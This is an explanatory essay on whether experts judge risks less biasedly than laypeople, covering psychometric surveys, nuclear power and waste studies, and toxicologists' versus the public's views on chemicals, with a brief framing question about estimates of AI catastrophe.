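# Expert and lay judgments of risk: does expertise remove bias?

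## What do "risk", "expert" and "bias" mean in this research?

Risk perception research is the study of how people judge the dangers of activities, substances and technologies. It developed alongside risk analysis, the attempt to calculate those dangers, which became a separate field after the late 1960s as public concern about new technologies rose. Calculated and intuitive answers often differ, and radiation is a standard example. In *The perception gap*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (2012) reports that surveys in the United States and elsewhere consistently find that the public rates nuclear power and nuclear waste as high risks, and medical X-rays and natural radon gas as much lower ones. Most radiation experts rate nuclear power and nuclear waste lower than the public does, and X-rays and radon higher.

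The usual explanation, that experts know the facts and the public has feelings, assumes that both sides are answering the same question and that someone has checked the experts' answer. It may be right in a given case, but it fits the radiation example badly, since a public that simply feared radiation should fear radon too. In *Risk*, a guide to risk controversies for a committee of the US National Research Council, Baruch Fischhoff warned that blaming such disputes on public misunderstanding of the science is often wrong and breeds disrespect on both sides.

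An expert is a person with professional training or standing in the field a hazard belongs to, and a layperson has no professional training in the hazard at issue. Neither definition requires skill at estimating the size of a risk. Fischhoff uses "expert" more strictly, for someone who has studied the particular issue, and counts even the most accomplished scientists as laypeople outside their trained field. A toxicologist who has fed a chemical to rats, for example, is an expert on its effects on those rats, but may know little about how rats differ from people or how people come into contact with the chemical. Both affect how many people it will harm. Fischhoff argues that the further experts go beyond an established kind of study, the more their answers depend on their own judgment, and that when there are no credible data, they have only judgment to rely on.

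### How a psychometric survey works

Much of the evidence on how experts and laypeople differ comes from psychometric surveys, in which people rate many hazards on riskiness and on qualities such as dread and familiarity. The method began as a reply to the engineer Chauncey Starr, who in 1969 tried to infer acceptable levels of risk from data on accidents and benefits. Starr assumed that society had found a roughly optimal balance between risk and benefit by trial and error. He concluded that people accept about a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives, that bring the same benefit. In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues instead asked people directly what levels of risk they found acceptable.

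Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 survey online with as few changes as they could. Participants saw a list of thirty activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. One group judged only the risks and another only the benefits. The risk group was asked to consider the risk of dying as a consequence of each item, including indirect deaths. For electricity, that meant considering the miners who dig the coal as well as the people who touch a live wire. They ranked the items by risk, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so 20 meant twice as risky. A person's score for an item is its perceived risk.

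Both groups then judged whether each risk was too high, acceptable, or low enough that it could rise, and by what factor it should change. Finally, they rated each risk on nine seven-point scales. Five covered whether the risk is voluntary, whether death comes at once or later, how precisely the people exposed know the risk, how precisely scientists know it, and whether personal skill can avert it. The other four covered whether the risk is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it at a gut level, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

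The researchers average the answers for each hazard and apply factor analysis, which finds scales that rise and fall together and combines them into a few composite scores. In the replication, two composites accounted for 84% of the variation in the nine scales. One is dread, which covers qualities such as catastrophic, fatal, uncontrollable and involuntary. Air travel is an example, because a crash kills many people at once and the passengers can do nothing about it. The other is unknown risk, which covers qualities such as new, unobservable, delayed and poorly understood. Food colouring scores high on unknown risk because any harm would come late and the people eating it have little idea how large the risk is.

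Two further concepts, affect and worldview, describe the person judging a risk more than the hazard itself. Affect is a quick feeling that something is good or bad, and it can influence judgments of both risk and benefit. Someone who loves open wood fires may think the warmth is a great benefit and the smoke is harmless, without having looked into either. A worldview is a general attitude to society and authority, such as egalitarianism, individualism or enthusiasm for technology. If two neighbours read the same notice about a planned waste incinerator, the one who thinks companies push their pollution onto poor districts will expect more harm from it than the one who thinks owners should be free to build.

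In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, the composites for dread and unknown risk accounted for about 60% of the variation in average perceived risk. Higher dread went with higher ratings, but a higher score on unknown risk went with *lower* ratings, by about the same amount. The highest-rated risks were handguns, nuclear power, smoking and fire fighting, and only nuclear power among them is at all novel. The sample was small (75 people, of whom 33 rated the risks), so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the popular claim that people fear whatever is strange to them needs more support than the existence of an "unknown" factor.

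The link between dread and perceived risk also depends on whether people's answers are averaged. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reanalysed the individual answers of 95 laypeople. Across thirty hazards, average dread and average perceived risk had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. When they compared individuals on one hazard at a time, the correlation averaged only 0.19. Some of that drop is noise, since people make careless marks and use the scales differently. But dread explains why laypeople rate nuclear power and bicycles differently much better than it explains why two people disagree about nuclear power.

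The researchers also choose the scales. When Timothy Earle and Michael Lindell asked the public open-ended questions about industrial facilities, nobody mentioned the welfare of future generations, though it had seemed to be a concern in surveys that asked about it specifically.

### Level, structure and accuracy

Comparisons of experts with laypeople conflate three questions: whether experts give lower risk ratings (level), whether their ratings depend on different things (structure), and whether their ratings are closer to the truth (accuracy). A yes to one does not answer the other two.

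In an invented example, Ana, a safety engineer, and Ben, a layperson, each estimate how many people in their country die every year from falling off ladders and from house fires. The true figures are 100 for ladder falls and 300 for house fires.

| The only difference | What each relies on | Ana's estimates (ladders, fires) | Ben's estimates (ladders, fires) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Both: accident reports | 50, 150 | 200, 600 |
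| Structure | Ana: accident reports; Ben: how helpless a victim would be | 150, 250 | 150, 250 |
| Accuracy | Both: accident reports | 110, 290 | 150, 250 |

In the top row, Ana is less worried than Ben but no more accurate, since her estimate is half the true value and his is double. In the middle row, they give the same answer for different reasons. The difference would show only if something changed. For example, a new set of accident reports would change Ana's answer but not Ben's. In the bottom row, they use the same evidence and their estimates have the same average, but Ana has read the reports more carefully.

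Psychometric surveys measure level and structure well, but they compare ratings only with other ratings, so they cannot establish accuracy without a record of what happened. Agreement with death statistics shows that experts are right only where those statistics exist, are sound, and measure the thing in dispute.

### What people count when they count risk

Sven Ove Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, distinguishes four common uses of "risk": an unwanted event (lung cancer), its cause (smoking), its probability (10%), and its statistical expectation value (the harm weighted by its probability). Risk analysts mostly use the last. If 200 divers each face a 0.1% chance of death, the expected number of deaths is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2. Expected deaths from different accidents can be added together. An operation with a 1% chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2%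 chance of one that kills one person has an expected toll of 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07.

Measuring risk by expected deaths is convenient, but it equates a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people die with a 1 in 10 chance that 10 people die. Both come to one expected death, yet many people would not treat them alike. Hansson quotes a calculation from 1985 in which the worst reactor meltdown normally considered kills 50,000 people and has a probability of 1 in 100 million per reactor per year. That is 0.0005 expected deaths per reactor per year, about 2% of the average health effects of reactor accidents. An analyst who adds up expected deaths would therefore give the worst case little weight, even though it is the main concern for someone who objects to nuclear power because it could kill 50,000 people at once.

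Even when risk is measured by counting deaths, someone has to choose what to divide them by. In an example Slovic uses, American coal mining became much safer per ton of coal from 1950 to 1970 but slightly more dangerous per worker. Fischhoff, who uses the same case, attributes the difference to productivity. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 miners dig a million tons and 10 of them die, and that years later, with better machines, 500 miners dig a million tons and 6 die. Deaths per million tons have fallen from 10 to 6, while deaths per thousand miners have risen from 10 to 12. Either measure can be reasonable, depending on its use. Edmund Crouch and Richard Wilson, who made the 1950–1970 comparison, suggested that a government that needs a certain amount of coal should use the per-ton figure and a labour leader the per-worker one.

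Laypeople's wider use of "risk" can look like the same kind of choice. Fischhoff reports that when researchers ask laypeople for deaths in an average year, their figures are fairly similar to the experts'. When researchers ask about "risk", experts give roughly the same numbers again, but laypeople's answers change because they also weigh such things as the potential for catastrophe and who bears the danger. *Understanding Hazards and Risks*, a 1989 National Academies chapter, lists other qualities that raise public concern, including harm to children, irreversible effects and distrust of the institutions in charge.

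In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999), Slovic concludes that danger is real but risk is "socially constructed", and that whoever controls the definition of risk controls which solution looks rational. According to Hansson, much risk research works on the opposing assumption that there is an objective level of risk, which analysts can calculate and people perceive more or less accurately. Fischhoff takes a middle position, that actual risks exist but nobody knows what they are, so a conflict between "actual" and "perceived" risk is really a conflict between two sets of perceptions.

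The two views conflict less than they seem to. Whether to count deaths per ton or per worker is a question of values, and Slovic and colleagues are right that scientists have no special insight into it. Once the measure is chosen, the death rate is a matter of fact, and anyone who believes that deaths per ton went up is wrong, whatever their values. Probabilities are matters of fact too, so someone who thinks that one flight in a hundred crashes is wrong even under a broader definition of risk.

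Different meanings of "risk" cannot explain every dispute between experts and laypeople. The psychometric instructions asked about the risk of dying. When the two groups judge catastrophic potential directly, they agree on some technologies but disagree on others, including nuclear power, about what could happen and how bad it would be. Slovic's position is strongest where the risk estimate itself rests on judgment, because a scientist's values can then influence the choice of assumptions, and there is no count to correct them.

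### Bias needs a standard

Bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy every morning is biased, whereas small errors in both directions would only make it imprecise. This definition is awkward for risk research because nobody can call a risk judgment biased without saying what it should have matched.

When deaths are counted, the count can be the standard for judging bias. Hansson observes that people learn how often a car's airbag fails in a collision by collecting statistics from collisions. Anyone who calls a judgment biased must still name the measure, because a miner's claim that the job has become more dangerous contradicts the figure for deaths per ton but matches the one for deaths per worker.

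When an event has never or hardly ever happened, its frequency can't be reliably counted, so researchers have to judge estimates by weaker standards. One is whether an estimate is consistent with what else is known. Engineers estimate the chance of a rare accident by multiplying the chances of the failures that lead to it. If each of two safety valves fails in a given year with probability 1/500, the chance that both fail seems to be 1/500 × 1/500, or 1 in 250,000. That holds only if the failures are independent. If careless maintenance disables both valves together once in 10,000 years, the true chance is at least 25 times higher. An analyst who always leaves out such shared causes will always underestimate the risk, and a critic can show this without waiting for an accident.

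Another standard is that judgments should not depend on anything unrelated to the hazard. Fischhoff says a second expert should be able to repeat the work and get the same result, and that political views and money should not affect it. If two toxicologists read the same data and differ according to who pays them, at least one is wrong, though we can't tell which from the difference alone. Agreement doesn't prove that experts are right, since a whole profession can share a mistake.

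The remaining standard is the estimator's record on other events. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster who says "70% chance of rain" on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Psychological studies find that people tend to be overconfident in their probability estimates, but Hansson, who cites these studies, cautions that nobody knows how much overconfidence distorts professional risk analysis. Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts with known outcomes, so it cannot be used to judge a claim about a single event. A good record in one task is also limited evidence of how well someone will do in another, partly because tasks differ in learnability, the extent to which they supply the data and feedback needed to improve.

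Hansson gives the example of an expert panel that puts the chance of a new medical micro-organism becoming virulent at 1 in 100 million. If the organism stays harmless, that outcome is nearly as consistent with a chance of 1 in 1,000 as with the panel's figure. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the panel's analysis is unsound, and the chance of virulence in that case is 1 in 1,000, then the overall chance is about 1 in a million. This is a hundred times the panel's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the experts are wrong. A member of the public who worries about that possibility need not have misunderstood anything.

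AI researchers, AI safety researchers and the public disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe. Safety researchers are the AI researchers whose main work is preventing harm from advanced AI. In an AI catastrophe, AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or a disaster of similar scale. No such catastrophe has happened, so the question is whether psychologists' findings about risk judgments in other fields give good reason to discount any group's estimates.

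## How did experts and the public rate nuclear power?

Much of the belief that experts judge risks by the facts and laypeople by their fears goes back to one small study. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein first reported it in 1979, in *Rating the Risks*, and published a fuller analysis in 1985. The lay participants were university students, members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), and members of the Active Club (a community service club for business and professional people). The experts were 15 professional risk assessors.

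All participants judged the risk of dying from each of thirty activities and technologies, for American society as a whole. They used the scale described earlier, on which the least risky item gets a 10. The researchers urged them to keep cross-checking and adjusting their numbers until they believed the numbers were right.

*Perception of Risk and the Future of Nuclear Power* (Slovic, 1994) reports that League members and students rated nuclear power the riskiest of the thirty hazards, while Active Club members ranked it eighth and the experts ranked it twentieth. But the experts ranked medical X-rays higher than the lay groups did, placing them seventh, while the lay groups placed them between 17th and 24th.

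For 25 of the hazards, the researchers also found technical estimates of how many Americans died from each one per year. They calculated how closely each group's average ratings followed those estimates.

| Group | Rank of nuclear power among 30 hazards | Correlation of risk ratings with annual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| League of Women Voters | 1 | 0.62 |
| Students | 1 | 0.50 |
| Active Club | 8 | 0.56 |
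| Experts | 20 | 0.92 |

Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variation that two measures share, which is about 85% for the experts and 25% to 38% for the lay groups. The researchers concluded that the experts took "risk" to mean annual deaths. The correlations do not show that the experts had the right numbers, because someone who thought every hazard killed ten times as many people as it does would score just as well. The Active Club came closest to the experts on nuclear power, but its ratings followed deaths no more closely than the League's did, so a group's view of reactors is a poor guide to how well it judges risks in general.

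The experts and the lay groups disagreed about more than nuclear power. The experts rated electric power, surgery and swimming as riskier than the lay groups did, and police work and mountain climbing as much less risky. The climbing result can be explained without dread. Few people climb mountains, so climbing kills few Americans in total, even if it is very dangerous for each climber. Swimming kills more because millions of people swim, though it is fairly safe for each of them. A layperson who pictured one climber on a cliff would give climbing a high rating, even though the instructions asked about the risk to society as a whole.

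### The disaster multiplier

The researchers also asked laypeople to estimate how many people each hazard kills in an average year, and how many times higher the toll would be in a disastrous year. They called the second number the disaster multiplier. Someone who thinks nuclear power kills 50 people in an average year and gives a multiplier of 400 expects 20,000 deaths in a disastrous one.

Almost 40% of respondents gave answers that implied nuclear power would cause more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter gave answers that implied at least 100,000. *Rating the Risks* contrasts these figures with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The study estimated that the worst credible accident, in the worst weather and near the densest population, would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. It put the odds against such an accident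 in the next year at about 2,000,000 to 1 with 100 reactors running. The worst case therefore adds less than 0.002 expected deaths a year, which makes little difference to a rating based on annual deaths.

The comparison is unfair to the laypeople in one respect. Prompt deaths exclude cancers that appear years later, but respondents could have counted those cancers in a "disastrous year." Slovic also notes that the earliest technical assessments of reactors described worst cases with tens of thousands of deaths and devastation over an area the size of Pennsylvania. Those projections were widely publicized, including by the film *The China Syndrome*, which opened two weeks before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. In the 1985 calculation that Hansson quotes, the worst meltdown normally considered would cause 50,000 deaths. A layperson who expected 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year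 was therefore within the range that analysts had published, though one who expected several hundred thousand was not.

The two sides disagreed more about how likely a disaster was. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that opponents of nuclear power expected a serious accident within their lifetime, with hundreds of thousands or even millions of deaths. The nuclear industry held that a major accident was extremely unlikely and that several layers of safety systems would limit the damage if one happened.

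Some of the laypeople's expectations are hard to defend on any definition of risk. When the same three researchers asked people to describe a "typical reactor accident", the answers resembled the aftermath of a nuclear war, though a typical accident should be much milder than the worst one. They first asked this before Three Mile Island. When they asked again afterwards, the descriptions were even more extreme, although that accident had looked nothing like a nuclear war.

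*Rating the Risks* concludes that the potential for disaster explains much or all of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its estimated death toll. Disaster potential can't explain the lay ratings as a whole, because most of the thirty hazards, such as power mowers, have little of it.

### The same description, a different rating

All four groups also rated the thirty hazards on the nine qualities described earlier. The experts' average answers were much like everyone else's. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale: involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. X-rays and non-nuclear electric power scored much better.

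The researchers could predict the League's and students' risk ratings almost perfectly from the ratings of dread and lethality and the estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. But the experts' risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine qualities.

The experts agreed with the public that a reactor could kill many people at once, against their will, but they still ranked nuclear power twentieth. In the terms used earlier, this is a difference in structure. Teaching laypeople more about reactors might therefore not close the gap, since the two groups already described the hazard in much the same way.

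Experts and the public could give similar ratings on these scales and still see the risk differently. On the dread scale, respondents rate whether people can think about a risk calmly, so an expert who feels no dread can still correctly report that others do. The catastrophe scale has only seven points, so someone who imagines a reactor accident killing 3,000 people and someone who imagines one killing 300,000 can both choose the highest rating.

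It is also unclear whether the qualities *caused* the lay ratings. People who strongly dislike nuclear power may rate it as dreaded, deadly and risky for that reason alone. The qualities would then predict the risk ratings almost perfectly without causing them.

### How much can 15 experts show?

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, argue that the common view that experts judge risk better rests on this one study, and that the study can't support it. They doubt that its 15 experts were experts in the relevant sense. Nobody is likely to have professional knowledge of mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans all at once. A risk assessor knows methods for estimating deaths and may have seen more death statistics than most people, but may know as little about reactor cooling as a League member.

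The result is probably reliable for these 15 experts, because their average ratings could hardly have had a correlation of 0.92 with the death estimates if the ratings had been mostly noise. But the answers of 15 risk assessors are little evidence of how nuclear engineers, doctors or toxicologists would have rated the same risks.

A more serious objection is that the researchers asked everyone about the "risk of dying" and then scored the answers against annual deaths, without making that standard clear to the laypeople. Wright and colleagues think the experts understood the task as estimating a quantity, while the laypeople may have understood it as judging how bad each hazard is. If so, the lay correlations of 0.50 to 0.62 understate what laypeople know about death rates. The instructions did mention dying and ask for accuracy, which weakens the objection, but the difference between 0.92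 and 0.56 still can't be treated as a difference in knowledge.

*Facts vs. Fears*, by Slovic and colleagues, describes a separate set of experiments that tested that knowledge more directly. Researchers told students and League members that about 50,000 Americans die in motor vehicle accidents each year, then asked them to estimate annual deaths from forty other causes. People generally knew which causes were the most and least common, but they overestimated rare ones and underestimated common ones. They estimated 183 deaths a year from botulism, which actually killed 2 people, and about 24,000 from heart disease, which killed 738,000. Better instructions would therefore have removed only part of the gap between lay ratings and death rates.

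This squeezing of the range also helps to explain why the experts in this study, as Wright and colleagues point out, gave higher ratings than every lay group to 26 of the 30 hazards, when experts in most other comparisons see less risk than the public does. The higher ratings don't show that the experts were more worried, because each person rated the hazards as multiples of the item they thought least risky. Suppose two people both think cars kill 50,000 people a year, but one thinks the safest item on the list kills 10 people and the other thinks it kills 1,000. The first will rate cars 100 times as high as the second, though they agree about cars. The experts used a much wider range of numbers than the laypeople did, which raises nearly all their scores. Ranks don't have this problem, so the twentieth place for nuclear power is more informative than any comparison of scores.

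The study is weakest as a verdict on nuclear power, which is what people most often want from it. The researchers could use counts of known victims for handguns and commercial aviation, but for nuclear power they had to rely on estimates, which *Rating the Risks* describes as "uncertain inferences about incompletely understood processes". Where the experts' rating of nuclear power matched the technical estimate, the match showed only that one group of experts agreed with another. An official review in 1978 also found that the Reactor Safety Study had understated the uncertainty of its results. The correlation of 0.92 is good evidence that the experts' ratings followed death rates for hazards with known victims, but it offers hardly any support for their rating of nuclear power.

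### Was the public wrong about reactors?

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein worried that faulty perceptions of risk would misdirect efforts to protect people. In *Facts vs. Fears*, they suspect that perceptions of nuclear power are distorted by the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely if examples come easily to mind. Nuclear accidents are very easy to imagine because they get heavy news coverage and remind people of nuclear war. Reassurance can even backfire. In one of the paper's examples, an engineer tries to show that burying nuclear waste in a salt bed is safe by going through all the improbable ways it could leak, and the listeners leave thinking they had no idea so many things could go wrong.

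The same chapter also argues that public fears of nuclear power are not irrational. People knew that experts disagreed about reactors and had been wrong about radiation before, as when doctors irradiated enlarged tonsils or officials let people watch atomic bomb tests from close by. The authors add that experts, too, can fail to imagine how a system could break down, and that the disagreement between experts and the public does not show which side is closer to the truth. They quote the physicist John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power, who thought a safety analysis of such a complex system was so likely to contain serious errors that the tiny accident probability it produced was meaningless.

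By 1994, Slovic had moved further from blaming the public for the gap. He attributed the problem to people's distrust of the scientists, companies and agencies that managed the technology, not to public ignorance or irrationality. He thought that public relations would not help, but that competent regulation, more public oversight and a trouble-free record might.

Slovic argues in part that an accident can be a signal. A train wreck that kills many people causes little alarm beyond the victims' families and friends, because everyone already knows the risks of trains. A small reactor accident can cause enormous alarm, because people take it as a warning of what could happen next. This can be sound reasoning. Suppose someone who lives near a plant is 95% sure that the engineers are right and a serious accident will happen there once in 10,000 years, but allows a 5% chance that they have missed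 something and the true rate is once in 50 years. If an accident happens in the first year, this person should now be about 91% sure that the engineers missed something. A year *without* an accident would only have lowered the 5% to 4.9%. Slovic observes that people lose trust quickly and regain it slowly, and this calculation shows the same pattern for rare disasters.

Three Mile Island is harder to interpret than this example. Some people took it as proof that a catastrophic meltdown was possible, and others as proof that the safety and containment systems worked. Both had a point, because the accident was evidence that serious failures happen more often than people had hoped, but also that they need not kill thousands. Slovic's account of trust explains why the public would revise its estimate of how often accidents happen. It does less to excuse the belief that a typical accident resembles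 a nuclear war, because that belief is false no matter who runs the plant.

Slovic argues that people fear reactors more than X-rays because nuclear energy became linked with Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In an essay printed alongside Slovic's, the historian Spencer Weart describes a very different mood before the war. By 1930 about a hundred patent medicines contained radium, and mineral springs advertised how radioactive their water was. People then were making the opposite mistake about the same hazard, by underestimating the danger of radiation.

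### Nuclear waste

*Decidedly Different* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1993) compared the public with people who worked with nuclear technology, which avoided one flaw of the thirty-hazard study. The researchers took questions from a national survey of the public and gave them to people attending a meeting of the American Nuclear Society, a professional association. The questions covered the risks, costs and benefits of a proposed underground repository for high-level nuclear waste, whether respondents trusted the programme's managers, and what images the repository brought to mind.

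In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*, Slovic, Flynn and Layman describe a telephone survey of more than 2,500 people in the autumn of 1989 and call the overall picture of public opinion from more than a dozen surveys uniformly negative. When interviewers asked a representative sample of Americans what an underground nuclear waste repository made them think of, almost everyone named only frightening or problematic things. Flynn and colleagues found that the people at the meeting differed from the public on most of the questions and had a vastly different idea of what a repository would be.

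This is better evidence about nuclear experts than the ratings of 15 general risk assessors. But people who attend a nuclear society's meeting tend to have careers in the industry, and may have chosen them because they already thought the technology was safe. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of their knowledge from the effect of their jobs, and scientists as a whole disagree about nuclear waste. It also can't show who was right, because a repository must hold its waste for thousands of years and none has existed that long.

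The images are still informative. If an engineer pictures sealed containers in dry rock and a member of the public pictures a poisoned desert, they are rating different things, and telling them both the same probability of a leak would not make their ratings agree.

### Comparisons since 2020

Experts and the public still disagree about how likely nuclear accidents are. *Nuclear power* (2026), a white paper from IPUR, a risk institute at the National University of Singapore, reports that people in surveys consistently call accidents "likely" or "quite likely", while experts put the probability very low. It treats this as an example of a general tendency to overestimate rare catastrophes. It also reports that experts stress how much safer newer reactor designs are, whereas the public largely doesn't distinguish them from old ones. Slovic had expected this in 1994, when he asked why people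 who didn't believe the experts about waste would believe them about a new generation of reactors.

"Likely" is hard to compare with an engineer's probability, though, because it doesn't specify a period or a number of reactors. If the chance of a serious accident is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, an accident at any one plant is very unlikely, but the chance of at least one among 400 such reactors over 25 years is about 63%. An expert who calls an accident very unlikely and a layperson who calls one likely could therefore both be right. To show that the public overestimates the danger, a survey would have to ask both groups about the same accident, the same set of reactors and the same period.

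Some newer research also uses "expert" loosely. *Comparative analysis of the perception of nuclear risk among two populations (expert/non-expert)*, a study from France, where reactors supply more than 70% of the electricity, compared students with firefighters, who served as the "experts." Firefighters may know a great deal about responding to a radiation emergency without knowing how often one will occur.

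In a poll by Bisconti Research (2026), 77% of Americans favoured using nuclear energy as one of the ways to generate electricity, but only 58% thought that most people in their community did. In 1994 Slovic thought it unlikely that nuclear power could easily regain public acceptance without revolutionary changes in how society manages risk, and that view now looks too pessimistic. The poll fits better with his prediction that people would tolerate the risk more readily if they saw a greater need for the electricity. It is not evidence that the public now accepts the experts' estimate of the danger, because a person can favour nuclear energy and still think an accident is likely.

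## Do toxicologists and laypeople reason differently about chemicals?

Surveys about nuclear power measured how risky people thought it was but revealed much less about how they thought it causes harm. In three surveys of toxicologists, the scientists who study poisons, researchers asked directly how respondents thought chemicals cause harm. Unlike the thirty-hazard study, these surveys included specialists in the subject.

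*Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, describes the 1988 American survey, in which 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, answered the same questionnaire. Writing and testing it took almost a year because the questions had to be simple enough for laypeople without seeming crude to toxicologists. The researchers later asked several thousand more people some of the questions, most of them in national samples.

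Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated part of this work in Canada for *Intuitive Toxicology II*. In March 1993 they mailed a survey to all 490 members of the Canadian Society of Toxicology, and 150 completed it. They compared the answers with those of 1,506 Canadian adults interviewed by telephone a year earlier. Both groups rated the health risks of a long list of hazards and agreed or disagreed with statements about chemicals. The toxicologists also interpreted some laboratory data. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996), also by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, used a similar survey sent to all 857 members of the British Toxicology Society, of whom 312 replied, but it had no British lay group.

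About two-thirds of the Canadian and British toxicologists didn't reply, and those who did may have had stronger views than the rest. Small differences in the results therefore mean little, but many of the differences are large.

### The dose makes the poison

Any substance can be harmful in a large enough dose. Two paracetamol tablets relieve a headache, but a whole bottle can destroy the liver. Toxicologists therefore want to know how much of a chemical someone takes in before judging whether it is dangerous.

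The two main possibilities at very low doses are that a chemical does no harm below some threshold, or that its risk shrinks with the dose without ever reaching zero. Suppose a gram a day of some chemical gives 1 person in 10 cancer. A millionth of a gram a day then gives cancer to 1 person in 10 million if the risk is proportional to the dose, and to nobody if there is a threshold above that dose. Either way, someone who takes in that much will almost certainly not get cancer from it.

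Many laypeople reason differently from toxicologists about chemicals. The surveys included the statement that a person exposed to a chemical that can cause cancer will probably get cancer some day. About 84% of the Canadian toxicologists and 91% of the British ones disagreed. In the American survey, Neil and colleagues found that fewer than half of the Portland residents disagreed, and fewer than a quarter of a national sample did. Some respondents may have agreed only because cancer is common, but the toxicologists also knew that it is common. In the Portland survey, 30% of the public also did not agree that a 1 in 10 million lifetime risk of cancer from a chemical was too small to worry about.

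The researchers suggest that many laypeople think about carcinogens in terms of contagion or contamination, where any contact is harmful and the amount hardly matters, much as a person might reject a whole bowl of soup because a fly landed in it. They couldn't work out exactly how laypeople think carcinogens work, and they claim only that the answers are consistent with contagion. Some of the answers could have other explanations. For example, a person who hears "exposed to a chemical that can cause cancer" may picture a factory worker who breathed fumes for thirty years, because that kind of exposure gets into the news.

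Avoiding contact with a chemical is weak evidence of contagion thinking, because toxicologists do it too. Among the British toxicologists, 27.5% said they would not drink their tap water if it contained a carcinogen, even at levels below regulatory concern. Bottled water is cheap, so a person can refuse the tap water without believing a glass of it would cause cancer.

Laypeople also understand the dose principle for medicines. Neil and colleagues predicted this because people take medicines in measured amounts and know about overdoses. People have no such experience with pollutants and food residues. *Risks, risk assessment and risk competence in toxicology* (Stahlmann and Horvath, 2015) points out that these exposures are often far too small for the senses to detect. So the public seems to understand the principle but not to apply it to things it calls "chemicals".

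Toxicologists also disagree among themselves about whether carcinogens have a safe threshold. When Slovic and colleagues surveyed British toxicologists, 76% thought there was a safe threshold for carcinogens that don't damage DNA. Only 32% thought so for genotoxic carcinogens, which do damage DNA, and 59% disagreed. A layperson who believes that no dose of a DNA-damaging chemical is completely safe therefore agrees with most of the toxicologists surveyed, but would be wrong to conclude that any dose will probably cause cancer.

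### Natural chemicals and high risks

The two groups also disagreed about natural and man-made chemicals. In Canada, 56% of the public agreed that natural chemicals are less harmful than man-made ones, compared with 9% of the toxicologists. A chemical's toxicity is not determined by whether it comes from a plant or a factory. Nearly three-quarters of the Canadian toxicologists agreed that fruits and vegetables contain natural substances that can cause cancer, while the public was more likely to disagree.

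Toxicologists and members of the public in Canada rated the risk from 38 hazards as almost none, slight, moderate or high. The public was more likely than the toxicologists to choose "high" for 36 of the 38, often by a wide margin. Both groups rated smoking highest, and the public put ozone depletion second. The toxicologists rated smoking and car accidents far above everything else and most of the chemical hazards low.

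These ratings show that the public was more worried, though it may not have been more mistaken. The answers about dose are better evidence that laypeople were wrong, because the claim that exposure to a carcinogen makes cancer probable is false on any definition of risk.

### What do animal tests prove?

Toxicologists can't deliberately test poisons on people, so much of what they know comes from rats and mice. Neil and colleagues expected toxicologists to trust animal tests more than laypeople do, but the two groups in the United States hardly differed, and opinion was divided within each. The Canadian and British surveys used two of the same statements.

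| Group | Agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's | Agreed that if a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will in humans |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian public | 60% | 82% |
| Canadian toxicologists | 66% | 51% |
| British toxicologists | 48% | 35% |

Most people in both Canadian groups accepted the statement about animal studies, so it is odd that Slovic and colleagues describe both groups as lacking confidence in them. Still, a third of the toxicologists doubted their main method, which is a lot. More importantly, the mention of cancer made the public more confident in the animal evidence and the toxicologists less confident. The American toxicologists also doubted the statement about cancer, with 41% accepting it and 58% rejecting it, according to *Advancing the One Health Framework in EU Plant Protection Product Regulation*, a review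 of pesticide policy.

The public's answers could be consistent, since someone could believe that animal tests miss many dangers but are usually right when they find one. The toxicologists, however, had a specific reason for doubt, again related to dose. Laboratories give animals very large amounts of a chemical, which can kill cells and cause cancers that would not occur at lower doses. Among the British toxicologists, 86% agreed that animal cancer studies overestimate the risk to humans for this kind of reason.

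The British toxicologists were less consistent about what they could conclude. Only 30% thought animal studies let scientists accurately determine how much of a chemical would cause similar harm in humans, and most thought studies of human populations overestimate cancer risks. Yet 67% thought experts can make reasonably accurate numerical estimates of the health risks from chemicals in the environment. Slovic and colleagues could not explain this. Perhaps the toxicologists believed they could correct for errors whose direction they knew, but they would also need to know the size of those errors.

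Toxicologists can now also test chemicals on cells or with computer models. *Public views of animal testing and alternatives in chemical risk assessment* (2024) reports an online survey of 965 people, who thought cell tests were best at detecting harmful effects, followed by animal tests and then computer models. Professional risk assessors may be harder to persuade, despite their doubts about animal tests. In *Intuitive toxicology in the 21st century*, Bearth, Roth and colleagues (2024) surveyed European risk assessors and found that one obstacle to the alternatives is that assessors associate them with greater uncertainty.

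### Worried toxicologists and worried laypeople

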